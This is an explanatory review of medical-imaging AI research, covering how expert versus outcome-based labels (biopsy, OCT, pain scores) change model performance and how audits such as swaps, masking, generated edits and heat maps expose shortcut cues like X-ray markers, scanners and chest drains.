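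*Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained to find small growths in the lungs, using labels based either on the X-rays themselves or on CT scans. The CT-based labels gave better results. But they belonged to a different collection of X-rays, and they marked the growth's position pixel by pixel instead of labelling the whole image. Either of these differences, rather than the use of CT, could explain the improvement.

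### The same moles with two sets of labels

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) came much closer to a matched comparison. It used 804 close-up images of skin with biopsy results, half showing melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and half showing harmless moles. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals classified the images without seeing the biopsy results. An average of 21 dermatologists judged each image, and their majority verdict became the expert label. This label matched the biopsy for 527 of the 804 images, or 66%.

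The researchers trained one type of network on each set of labels and tested both versions against both sets. They used 384 of the images in rotation.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy against dermatologists | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

One version was trained on biopsy results and the other on dermatologists' verdicts. Each scored about 10 percentage points higher than the other when tested against the kind of label it was trained on. Biopsy is the better guide to whether a mole is cancerous, so the version trained on biopsy results was better. Researchers who had only the dermatologists' verdicts to test against would have chosen the other version.

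On the test images, the dermatologists' majority verdict matched the biopsy 65% of the time. If their mistakes had been random, no model could have been expected to match more than 65% of their verdicts. The model matched 75%, so it had learned to predict some of their mistakes. Measured against biopsy, it had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 59%, almost the same as the dermatologists' 72% and 59%. Because each label combined 21 opinions, most of the errors left in the labels were systematic, and training can't average those out.

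The model trained on biopsies shared some of these mistakes. It agreed with the dermatologists on 64.5% of the images, but would have agreed on only about 57% if its errors had been independent of theirs. Some moles are probably hard for both people and models to judge from a picture.

The dermatologists' low accuracy partly reflects the choice of cases. A doctor had considered every mole worth a biopsy, so easy cases were rare. Junior dermatologists also completed 92 of the 144 questionnaires. The experiment used only one type of network and a small set of images. All the test images came from a public collection that also supplied some of the training images, so a cue peculiar to that collection would have helped the model in both training and testing. The biopsy-trained model clearly used information that the dermatologists did not, but showing that this information was a stable feature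 of melanoma would require images from another source.

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) changed the labels used to score models instead of the labels used to train them. Radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge hospitals using only the images, and separately labelled the matching reports without seeing the images. The choice of labels changed which models ranked highest, and for some findings the best model under one set failed under the other. Both sets are expert judgments, so the experiment can't establish which ranking is right.

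The effect that changing the training label can have depends partly on how often the two labels disagree. *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation* describes 1,097 chest X-rays with both readings by certified physicians and laboratory results for tuberculosis. Of the X-rays the physicians called abnormal, 87% came from patients with tuberculosis, and of those they called unremarkable, 83% came from patients without it. The two labels therefore agree in roughly 86% of cases, compared with 66% for the moles, so training on laboratory results has less room to improve on the physicians' readings, at least for patients like these.

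### Prostate scans labelled from tissue

In *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on a harder task, in which the model has to mark where the cancer is. They used MRI scans of 115 men whose prostates surgeons had later removed, so pathologists could examine the whole organ. They trained on 75 of these men and tested on the other 40, as well as on a separate group of 275 men who had had biopsies of suspicious areas. Of those 275, 160 had cancer.

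To label a scan from tissue, the researchers needed to know which part of the scan each piece of tissue came from. They 3D-printed a mould from each patient's scan to hold the prostate while they cut it into slices with the same plane and spacing as the scan. They stained and digitised the slices, and software aligned each one with the corresponding scan image. The alignment was off by about 2 mm at the edge of the prostate and 3 mm inside it. The median gap between scan and surgery was 90 days, which the researchers consider acceptable because prostate cancer usually grows slowly. They left out lesions smaller than 250 cubic millimetres (about the size of a 6 mm cube), which seldom show on MRI and are most affected by alignment errors.

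Each scan in the surgical group had four sets of labels. Radiologists drew one set of outlines during routine care, before any biopsy. A pathologist made another by outlining the cancer on the tissue slices. An AI system that grades prostate tissue produced the other two, one marking whole lesions and the other individual pixels. For a model given only the MRI, the labels made from tissue are outcome labels, although another pathologist could check them against the slices.

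Among the 40 test patients, the lesions outlined by radiologists had on average about 68% of the volume of those outlined by the pathologist. Nine of the 40 had no confirmed radiologist outline, although all 40 had cancer. This is partly because radiologists can't see all of the cancer in the images, and partly because doctors in routine care often outline a lesion on only a few slices to save time. The pathologist did this too, but the AI system labelled every slice.

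The researchers trained four network designs on each set of labels. The table gives the AUC for finding cancer, averaged over patients, for three of the four sets.

| Test patients and scoring labels | Training labels | SPCNet | U-Net | Branched U-Net | DeepLabv3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, scored against pathologist | Radiologist | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| | Pathologist | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
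| | AI, whole lesions | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Biopsy, scored against radiologist | Radiologist | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | Pathologist | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| | AI, whole lesions | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In the surgical group, three of the four networks did better with the pathologist's labels than with the radiologists', by 0.03 to 0.05, while DeepLabv3+ did slightly worse. The individual gaps are weak evidence because there were only 40 patients and their results varied widely, giving each figure a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05. Every network did better with the AI system's whole-lesion labels than with the radiologists' labels. This is more persuasive, but part of the advantage may come from the AI system's labels covering every slice.

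The order reversed in the biopsy group, where every network did at least as well with the radiologists' labels as with either kind of tissue label. The only reference standard for these men was the radiologists' outlines, confirmed by biopsy, so any cancer that a radiologist had not outlined counted as healthy tissue. SPCNet's sensitivity was 70% with either the radiologists' or the pathologist's labels, but its specificity was 85% with the radiologists' labels and 73% with the pathologist's. The additional areas it flagged with the pathologist's labels may have been false alarms or cancers that the radiologists had missed, and it is impossible to tell which because verification was only partial.

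Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that models trained on radiologists' labels perform worse than models trained on tissue labels. As with the moles, though, models tended to score better when tested against the kind of label they were trained on, and here the differences were small. The surgical results deserve more weight because examining a whole prostate under the microscope shows the disease much more directly than an outline on a scan does, but the evidence for tissue labels is still modest.

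The radiologists' labels also contained information from the tissue. The researchers counted an outline as cancer only if the AI system had found cancer in at least 1% of the area inside it. This removed the radiologists' false alarms, which make up 32% to 50% of such outlines according to earlier work that Bhattacharya and colleagues cite. The experiment therefore measures the effect of missing lesions or drawing them too small. It doesn't show how a model would perform if it learned from everything the radiologists had considered suspicious, which would be a purer example of a label that experts can check.

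This study provides better evidence than most on whether the models found real signs of cancer. A patient's age or the make of the scanner may help a model predict whether there is cancer, but not which side of the prostate to mark. All the patients also came from one hospital and were scanned on one manufacturer's machines. A model that learned more from tissue labels was therefore probably using signs in the scan or a general tendency for tumours to grow in certain parts of the prostate. However, such uniform data cannot show how well the models would work at another hospital.

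The models learned from the pixel-level labels to distinguish aggressive from slow-growing cancer, although no human had drawn that distinction. Many tumours contain both types, and marking every pixel by hand would take a pathologist far too long. In the biopsy group, SPCNet had an AUC of 0.64 for finding slow-growing cancer when trained on these labels, and between 0.43 and 0.46 when trained on the other three sets of labels.

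### A few tissue labels or many expert labels

Matched comparisons use the same number of cases for each kind of label, but developers rarely have equal numbers of both. Tissue from an entire prostate is available only after surgery, whereas radiologists produce outlines and reports every day.

Ordinary biopsies are more common but cover the prostate unevenly. *AI-assisted prostate cancer detection and localisation on biparametric MR by classifying radiologist-positives* (2024) points out that doctors take only sparse, random samples from areas that looked normal to the radiologist, so the tissue labels there are unreliable and possibly biased. It proposes training only on areas that radiologists found suspicious, where the tissue labels are better. A model trained this way could help dismiss radiologists' false alarms, but its training data includes no examples of the cancers they overlook.

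Labels from radiologists can help a lot when there are enough of them. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Optimizing Diagnosis in Prostate Cancer* summarises a 2023 study by Bosma and colleagues with 7,756 MRI examinations. They began with a limited number of scans with lesions outlined by hand, then used information from radiologists' reports to generate labels for the rest. They tested the models at a different hospital, with tissue results as the reference standard.

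| Scans labelled by hand | AUC with hand labels only | AUC with report-based labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 3,050 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

With the reports' help, a model trained on 100 hand-labelled scans did almost as well as one trained on 3,050 without the reports. This is a success for expert labels, because the scoring did not favour them. But Bosma and colleagues did not train a model on tissue labels for comparison, so the result can't show whether 7,756 tissue labels would have been better.

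Researchers can also combine the two sources. In *Prostate-Specific Foundation Models for Enhanced Detection of Clinically Significant Cancer*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) used radiologists' labels confirmed by biopsy, much like the first set in the experiment by Bhattacharya, who also worked on this later model. They trained and validated the model on data from 4,401 patients from six institutions. In a reader study, the model scored 0.907 and the radiologists scored 0.805. A model trained on lesions that radiologists found can therefore outperform radiologists, provided that biopsies have removed their false positives.

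### Eye photographs labelled from a three-dimensional scan

Outcome labels are easier to collect when they come from a second instrument that does not harm patients. In diabetic macular edema, a major cause of vision loss, diabetes makes fluid build up in the macula, the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision, and the macula swells. Optical coherence tomography (OCT), a three-dimensional scan, measures retinal thickness directly, but it costs too much for most screening programmes, which use flat photographs.

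A flat photograph doesn't show retinal thickness, so graders look for hard exudates, deposits that often accompany the swelling but are a poor substitute for measuring it. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which only 42% of patients with hard exudates had macular edema on OCT, and another in which a third of the eyes with edema had no hard exudates in the photograph.

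Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok. They labelled each photograph by whether an OCT scan of the same eye showed that the centre of the macula was at least 250 micrometres thick. This label suits the decision it is meant to guide, because most of the major trials of the standard drug treatment used OCT thickness to decide who was eligible.

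On 1,033 further photographs, the model had an AUC of 0.89, with a specificity of 80% at a sensitivity of 85%. Three retinal specialists had sensitivities of 82% to 85% and specificities of 45% to 50% on the same photographs. In 1,000 eyes like these, about 728 would not have the condition. The model would wrongly flag about 146 of them, and each specialist would wrongly flag between 364 and 400.

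This comparison is between a model and people, so it can't isolate the effect of the label. Varadarajan and colleagues did not train a second network on the specialists' verdicts. The mole experiment suggests that such a network would probably have learned to look for hard exudates and repeated the specialists' false alarms. But some of the original model's advantage over the specialists could come from its consistency rather than its labels. The specialists were also applying an older standard of care, designed before doctors defined the condition by OCT. People who had practised on photographs paired with OCT results might have done better.

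The second test used 990 photographs from 554 patients in the United States, taken with a different camera. The reference standard came from a different OCT machine and used a slightly different definition of the condition. Only 7.8% of the eyes had the condition, compared with 27.2% in Bangkok. The model had a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 55% and 79% for trained graders. The model's sensitivity was much lower than in Bangkok, but the researchers had deliberately set its cut-off to match the graders' sensitivity. Its higher specificity at that sensitivity is a fairer sign that it still worked. A clinic would need its own OCT results to choose the cut-off this way.

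To find out which part of the photograph mattered, the researchers trained new models on images in which they had blacked out everything except a circle. They centred the circle either on the fovea, the middle of the macula, or on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. When the circle was centred on the fovea, the AUC was 0.75 with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's diameter and above 0.85 with a radius of one disc diameter, close to the performance on the full photograph. When it was centred on the optic disc, the AUC did not pass 0.8 until the radius was 2.5 disc diameters, which extends the circle roughly as far as the fovea.

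The cropping experiment rules out reliance on lettering or the edges of the photograph. It can't rule out reliance on cues throughout the image, such as a camera's colours. But all the Bangkok photographs came from the same type of camera, so the camera could not have predicted the label during training, and the model still outperformed people on photographs taken with a different camera in another country.

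Of the eyes the model missed, 35% were within 25 micrometres of the 250-micrometre threshold, compared with 17% of those the specialists missed. Of its false alarms, 28% were that close, compared with 20% of the specialists'. A model that estimates swelling should make more of its mistakes on borderline eyes than one that relies on a patient's age or general health. Together, these results are good evidence that the photographs contain signs of swelling that specialists overlook, though nobody has identified them.

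Researchers have used the same design for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. *Deep learning and optical coherence tomography in glaucoma*, a review, describes six such studies. In the first, Medeiros and colleagues trained a model to estimate the thickness of the retina's nerve fibre layer from a photograph, using OCT measurements as labels. The estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the real measurements and separated eyes with glaucoma from healthy eyes just as well as the measurements did (an AUC of 0.944, compared with 0.940). The imperfect estimates may have done as well because the model also picked up other signs of glaucoma in the photograph that go along with a thinner layer.

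### Knee X-rays labelled with pain

The data for the model that predicts knee pain from X-rays came from 4,172 people in the United States who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants rated the pain in each knee in a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The model learned from 25,049 X-ray observations and was tested on 11,320 from other patients.

The training labels were not purely outcomes. The network also had to predict 19 features that radiologists had graded, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the standard measure of severity. For each example it minimised:

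(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × sum of (feature − predicted feature)²

The constant λ sets the weight given to the radiologists' features. The researchers added these features to steer the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, but they chose the final model by how well it predicted pain. Expert-checkable labels can thus guide a model as it learns to predict an outcome.

The model's score explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. Both figures are low, as one would expect for something as variable as pain. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the model's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The model's score also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32%, compared with 16% for the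 grade) and education (30%, compared with 8%).

The researchers compared a model with a radiologists' grading scale that dates from decades-old research on white British patients. They also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, but only to check their image processing. It reproduced the grade closely, with an R² of 0.87, so it would probably have predicted pain about as well as the grade did. The improvement therefore likely came more from the label than from the network.

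The researchers checked several more ordinary explanations for this result. The score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and its coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. It predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade within every racial, income and education group, and within every band of body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. They also trained the model on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, its score explained 13% of the variance in pain and 31% of the racial gap, compared with 10% and 7% for the radiologists' grade.

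These checks show that the score is not merely a guess at the patient's race, weight or clinic, but they do not show how much of the 43% depends on such a guess. The share of the gap that a score explains depends on how strongly it predicts pain within each group and how far apart the groups' average scores are. Suppose the network recognises traces of race in an X-ray and adds five points to the pain it predicts for every Black patient. The score still predicts pain equally well within each group, so it passes the check. But the groups' averages are now five points further apart, so the score appears to explain more of the gap. Training rewards this adjustment whenever the network can detect race in the image and doing so improves its predictions of pain.

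An experiment that the researchers ran for another purpose helps distinguish the two explanations. They removed all Black patients from the training set and compared the resulting model with models trained on equally large sets that included them. The score from the model trained without Black patients explained roughly 20% of the racial gap, which was 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade explained, compared with an average of 4.9 times as much for the models trained with them.

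The researchers take this as evidence that diverse data help a model learn what causes pain in underserved groups. That may be right, since some kinds of damage could be more common in Black patients. But a model trained without Black patients also cannot learn that traces of race predict pain. The 20% is therefore the safer estimate of what the X-ray shows about the knee itself, though it could include traces of income, which is also related to both race and pain. The rest could come from knee damage or from traces of race.

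MRI results for about a fifth of the observations also raise doubt about whether hidden damage causes much of the racial gap. MRI shows cartilage and other soft tissue that X-rays don't, so it might be expected to reveal more of that damage. Yet radiologists' MRI scores explained only 2% of the gap, while the model's score explained 52% in the same patients. However, the researchers had reduced the MRI scores to ten yes-or-no variables, and radiologists may overlook the same kind of damage on both types of image.

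The best evidence that the model detects real damage is that its score predicted later outcomes. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at follow-up. The score also predicted whether the radiologists' grade would get worse, though the effect was small. Adjusting for all 19 features that radiologists record left the score's relation to pain almost unchanged, so it contained information beyond those features.

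The knee model could therefore rely on correlated cues more easily than the prostate and eye models could. A prostate model has to mark the right place, and an OCT scan measures the tissue that appears in the photograph, but a pain score also reflects many things outside the knee. The researchers say they could not determine which features of the knee the model used. A heat map showed that it responded mainly to the area around the joint, but that area could also contain traces of a patient's race or weight.

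The researchers calculated that if doctors judged severity by the model's score instead of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. They had no data on whether the additional patients would benefit. Surgery might help them if the model detects damage that radiologists overlook, but if it has partly learned who tends to be in pain, some of them would have a major operation on a knee that was not the main cause of their pain.

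## Audits of the cues that trained models use

An audit of a trained model is meant to establish which cues its answers depend on. DeGrave and colleagues tried several methods on one task, detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained networks the way recent publications had, using two datasets.

Dataset I's positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative images came from a US government hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the label perfectly. Dataset II was closer to ideal because both kinds of image came from the same region of Spain, but its negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

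The models did well on new images from their training dataset, but those trained on Dataset I lost half of their performance on Dataset II. Models trained on Dataset II also did badly on Dataset I, so drawing all of Dataset II's images from one region did not solve the problem. Simpler models showed the same gap.

X-rays usually carry a marker identifying the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers swapped the markers of a COVID-19-positive image and a negative one. This multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. When they instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, none changed the odds for the positive image as much, and only four did for the negative image.

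Patients' shoulders also tended to sit higher in the positive images. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700, again a larger increase than all but four of 1,000 random patches produced. These figures come from individual images, so they show how strongly a model can respond to a marker or a shoulder, but not its average response.

### A change of label that did not help

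The loss of performance had another possible explanation. X-rays in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the positive labels in Dataset II came from laboratory tests. If many of the patients who tested positive had clear lungs, even a model that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 would have missed their infections.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore labelled the Spanish images a second time, counting an image as positive only if the patient had tested positive and a radiologist had noted the disease. The gap remained, so neither infected patients with clear lungs nor the use of a laboratory result instead of an expert's verdict was the main reason the models failed.

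The new labels did not remove the difference between the sources. All the positive images still came from the COVID-19 collection, and the negative images dated from before the pandemic, when no radiologist would have noted COVID-19 however hazy the lungs looked. An image's source would therefore still help a model predict the radiologist's verdict.

DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless recommend more clinically relevant labels, such as a numerical score for the visible evidence of disease. This advice is consistent with their test if graders apply the same scale to every image, so that equally hazy lungs get the same score in an old X-ray and a new one. The image's source would then no longer determine the score, although the two could still correlate. The researchers did not train a model on such scores, so the advice is plausible but untested. Their audit more directly supports their other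 recommendation, to collect and process training images the same way as images from the patients the model will serve.

### Testing at another hospital

Tests on outside data can expose shortcuts that work only where the model was trained. But performance can also drop because the patients or labels differ, so the relabelling test was necessary.

A good result on the outside test is not conclusive either, because some shortcuts work in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both, and that the difference in positioning also carried over. Some of the models' performance on the outside test may therefore have come from shortcuts. The researchers conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' performance, though they did not measure that share directly.

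Using a chest drain as a cue for a collapsed lung is a clear example of a shortcut that carries over from one hospital's X-rays to another's. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on images from Stanford and from NIH. Half of the patients in each test had a collapsed lung. The table gives the AUC for models trained on 24,000 images.

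| Collapsed lungs in the test | Stanford images | NIH images |
|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Half with a drain | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| None with a drain | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The drain made about twice as much difference to the model's performance at the outside hospital. A standard outside test would have reported only an AUC like the 0.74 in the middle row, without showing how badly the model does on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Some of the gap may be because patients with drains had larger collapses that were easier to see.

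### Splitting the test set

Comparing a model's results on patients with and without a drain requires a record of who has one. With that record, scoring the two groups separately can reveal shortcuts that are not visible in the overall score.

Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) audited the cues used by a breast cancer model in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, with funding from the company Whiterabbit AI. They counted an exam as positive mainly when a biopsy found cancer within 12 months. In the test set, cancer was present in 0.9% of the US screening exams and 31.4% of the UK ones. The UK rate was higher because extra cancer cases were deliberately added to that collection.

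| AUC on screening exams | Original training | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| US | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| Both countries together | 0.945 | 0.920 |

The original model scored higher on the two countries' combined exams than on either country's exams alone, as in the earlier example of hospitals A and B. The researchers then balanced the training data by drawing half the cancers and half the exams without cancer from each country. The model improved in both countries but its combined score fell, so anyone who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse model.

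The researchers also built two lopsided test sets. Recognising the country improved performance on the first, which contained UK cancers and US exams without cancer, and worsened it on the second, which contained US cancers and UK exams without cancer. The difference in AUC between the two sets was 0.367 for the original model and 0.092 after balancing.

The scanner was another shortcut. In both countries, exams from the newer of two scanner models were more likely to show cancer (1.2% compared with 0.3% in the US, and 64.4% compared with 29.8% in the UK). A separate network identified the scanner from the image with an AUC of 0.978. Even after the researchers dealt with the other shortcuts, the cancer model generally gave higher scores to exams from the newer scanner. Its AUC was 0.083 higher in the US and 0.102 higher in the UK when guessing from the scanner would give the right answer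 than when it would give the wrong one. The combined AUC did not reveal this problem, since it was no higher than the AUC for the better-scoring scanner. The researchers could not try balancing the scanners because the US data contained too few exams from the older one, with only 14 cancers among those in the test set.

Splitting the data doesn't show whether a cue is legitimate. In the US data, cancer was about ten times as common in diagnostic exams as in routine screening. Diagnostic exams usually follow a symptom or a suspicious finding, so that difference probably exists at most hospitals. If a model detects that an exam is diagnostic and predicts a higher risk, the prediction is accurate, but the doctor already knows what kind of exam it is.

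### Masking and cropping

Masking means covering part of an image to test whether the rest still predicts the label. Tsue and colleagues removed the breast from the images and trained a model on the text markers alone. The model had an AUC of 0.691 on the US exams, where images without a marker were about twice as likely to show cancer.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) trained models on 93,203 Spanish chest X-rays with different parts covered. Blacking out only the lungs still shows their shape, so in one version they covered the lungs with a rectangle. The model trained on these images detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view. A radiology resident who examined images with the lungs covered found only 2 of 35 cases of disease.

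Most of this information was specific to the Spanish data. On US images, models trained with the rectangle had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.58 for the five conditions. Models trained on full images did better, but still not well, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72.

Training a new model on masked images shows that the surroundings contain information, but not that a model trained on full images uses it. To test this, the researchers also masked the test images for models trained on full X-rays. These models did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, which suggests that they rely heavily on the surroundings. However, an isolated pair of lungs is unlike anything the models had seen, and some of the conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, show partly outside the lungs' outline.

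Masking can also make a model appear to use the right cues when it does not. For glaucoma, the models seemed to rely on the optic disc, as they should, with an AUC of 0.78 when they saw only the disc and 0.58 when it was missing. But when the researchers slightly enlarged the visible patch in photographs of eyes with glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0. The model was responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Showing only the disc makes its size unusually obvious, so a model that sees the whole photograph may rely on size less.

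Cropping, as in the eye study, can't remove cues that are present throughout the image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that models can use contrast and sharpness, which depend on the X-ray equipment, as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Cropping the X-ray around the lungs would leave both cues in the image.

### Swaps and generated edits

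A swap changes one feature and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it gives direct evidence that the model responds to that feature. However, the auditor has to suspect the feature first. Pasting in a patch can also create unnatural edges, which is why DeGrave and colleagues needed random patches for comparison.

Generative models can make changes that cutting and pasting can't. DeGrave and colleagues trained one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, and positives into negatives. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of COVID-19, but also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the edited images to their new class. This method can reveal differences between the classes that nobody suspected, but it changes them all at once, so it doesn't show how much each one matters.

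*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds a chosen disease to an existing chest X-ray. Two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six diseases kept in the study, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on the results. The models' predictions also rose for diseases the researchers had not added. For example, adding a lung mass raised the Ark+ model's predictions for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points.

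The models seem to have learned partly that sick patients tend to have several things wrong with them. But the edits also often introduced an enlarged heart that nobody had requested. It appeared in 35% to 50% of images for most of the other diseases and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs, so a model that reported it was often correct. Cooke and colleagues also warn that edits may contain changes too subtle for readers to see.

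Adding edited images to the training data raised a model's AUC for fluid in the lungs from 0.766 to 0.901 on images from the training hospital, but only from 0.762 to 0.796 on Spanish images. The new model also tended to miss a second disease in the same image, because every edited image had exactly one disease added.

Cooke and colleagues then repeated the edit test on the new model, using the same tool that had produced its training images. *RoentMod* reports that the model had largely stopped relying on other diseases, but the model may have just learned how the tool edits images. Its modest gains on real images from other hospitals are better evidence that the retraining helped. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) avoids the circularity of the repeated test by using different generators for training and auditing.

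Audits of trained models need controls. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) ran an edit-based audit on classifiers trained with shuffled labels, which could not have learned to recognise melanoma. The edits still had statistically significant effects on these classifiers. Edits to the pigmentation of moles had about four times as much effect on the properly trained classifiers as on the average shuffled one. This comparison is more informative than a significance test on a single model.

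### Heat maps

A saliency map, or heat map, colours each part of an image by its importance to the model's answer. Many methods calculate importance from how much the answer would change if a pixel changed slightly. The maps in the COVID-19 audit highlighted markers, image corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs, so the researchers knew what to swap.

Heat maps are useful for finding possible shortcuts, but they are weak evidence on their own. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most analyses examine the maps image by image and assume that people can see the shortcut. A map that highlights the lungs looks the same whether the model uses haziness or the sharpness of the image. Cooke and colleagues also cite studies in which maps stayed almost identical after researchers randomised the model's weights, so some maps may mostly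 trace edges in the picture.

One remedy is to test whether altering the area a heat map highlights affects the model's answer. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated images, requires a heat map to beat the best trivial alternative under more than one kind of alteration. No heat map method passed for a detector that labeled 96 of 100 edited frames as real, though most of the same methods passed for another detector. A method that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

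### Controls for patient traits

Age and sex affect the whole body, so an auditor can't mask them. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks detect them easily. The AUC for recognising sex was between 0.96 and 1.00 in three datasets. The AUC for obesity, which only one dataset recorded, was 0.91.

The researchers tested whether networks would use such traits by building training sets in which a trait matched the diagnosis perfectly and test sets in which the two were unrelated. When the trait was sex, the AUC for heart failure was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on data without the match. For pneumonia in two larger datasets, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. At least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and X-ray to produce the heart failure labels, so careful expert labels did not prevent the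 shortcut. The experiment shows what networks do under an extreme correlation, which few real datasets would have.

Jabbour and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia in patients whose diagnosis was unrelated to the trait, then retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure. When age was the shortcut, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84.

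A model can contain information about a trait without relying on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained 125 versions of a chest X-ray model that encoded age to different degrees. When the training data had an exaggerated link between age and disease, the versions that encoded age more strongly had error rates that varied more with age. This pattern did not appear when the researchers had balanced the ages in the training data.

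The acne model showed the usual signs of using age as a cue: patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. But varying how strongly it encoded age had no clear effect on this inequality, so the inequality probably had another cause.

Brown and colleagues count the use of a trait as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. By this definition, a trait that improves predictions everywhere is not a shortcut, even if doctors can learn nothing from it about the patient's organs. Adjusting for known traits, as the researchers did in the knee pain study, also does not show whether doctors could learn anything about the patient's body from the cues a model uses.

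### Leaked results in employment tribunals

Text is easier to audit than images because researchers can list its phrases, read them and delete them. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether claims at UK employment tribunals would succeed, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. The models received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the published judgment with instructions to leave out the result. But judges write their account of the facts after deciding the case, so the summary can still contain traces of the decision.

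Law PhD students specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes of the 1,128 test claims from the same text. They also marked claims where the text revealed the outcome, and 26% of the claims were marked by at least one of the two annotators. All but one of the standard models did better on these claims than on the rest.

The researchers' best model used 5,000 three-word phrases, and they then had a language model pick 200 that might reveal the result. The table shows the macro-F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and weights wins, losses and other outcomes equally.

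| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Law PhD students | About 51 |
| Model trained on all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases deleted from the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |

A model that saw only the suspicious phrases outperformed the students. Beating experts who have the same input therefore doesn't show that a model has found something meaningful they missed, because it may instead have learned how judges write when a claim is about to fail.

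Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaks when they can but still find useful information without them. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because the list of phrases was unreliable. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, they agreed with each other on 73%, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53%. One listed phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to describe a type of wage claim, which everyone knows before the hearing. Some leaks probably remained in the text, and the retrained model could have used them.

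The surest remedy for leakage is to use documents written before the decision. Watson and colleagues cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when the researchers used such documents. But these documents may also lack legitimate information that later affects the judgment, so the comparison doesn't measure leakage alone.

### Genuine signs and shortcuts that travel

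These audits show how a model responds to a cue, but not why the cue is associated with the disease. Researchers call the chest drain a shortcut because they know that doctors insert it after diagnosing a collapsed lung, which they could not have learned from the model's behaviour alone.

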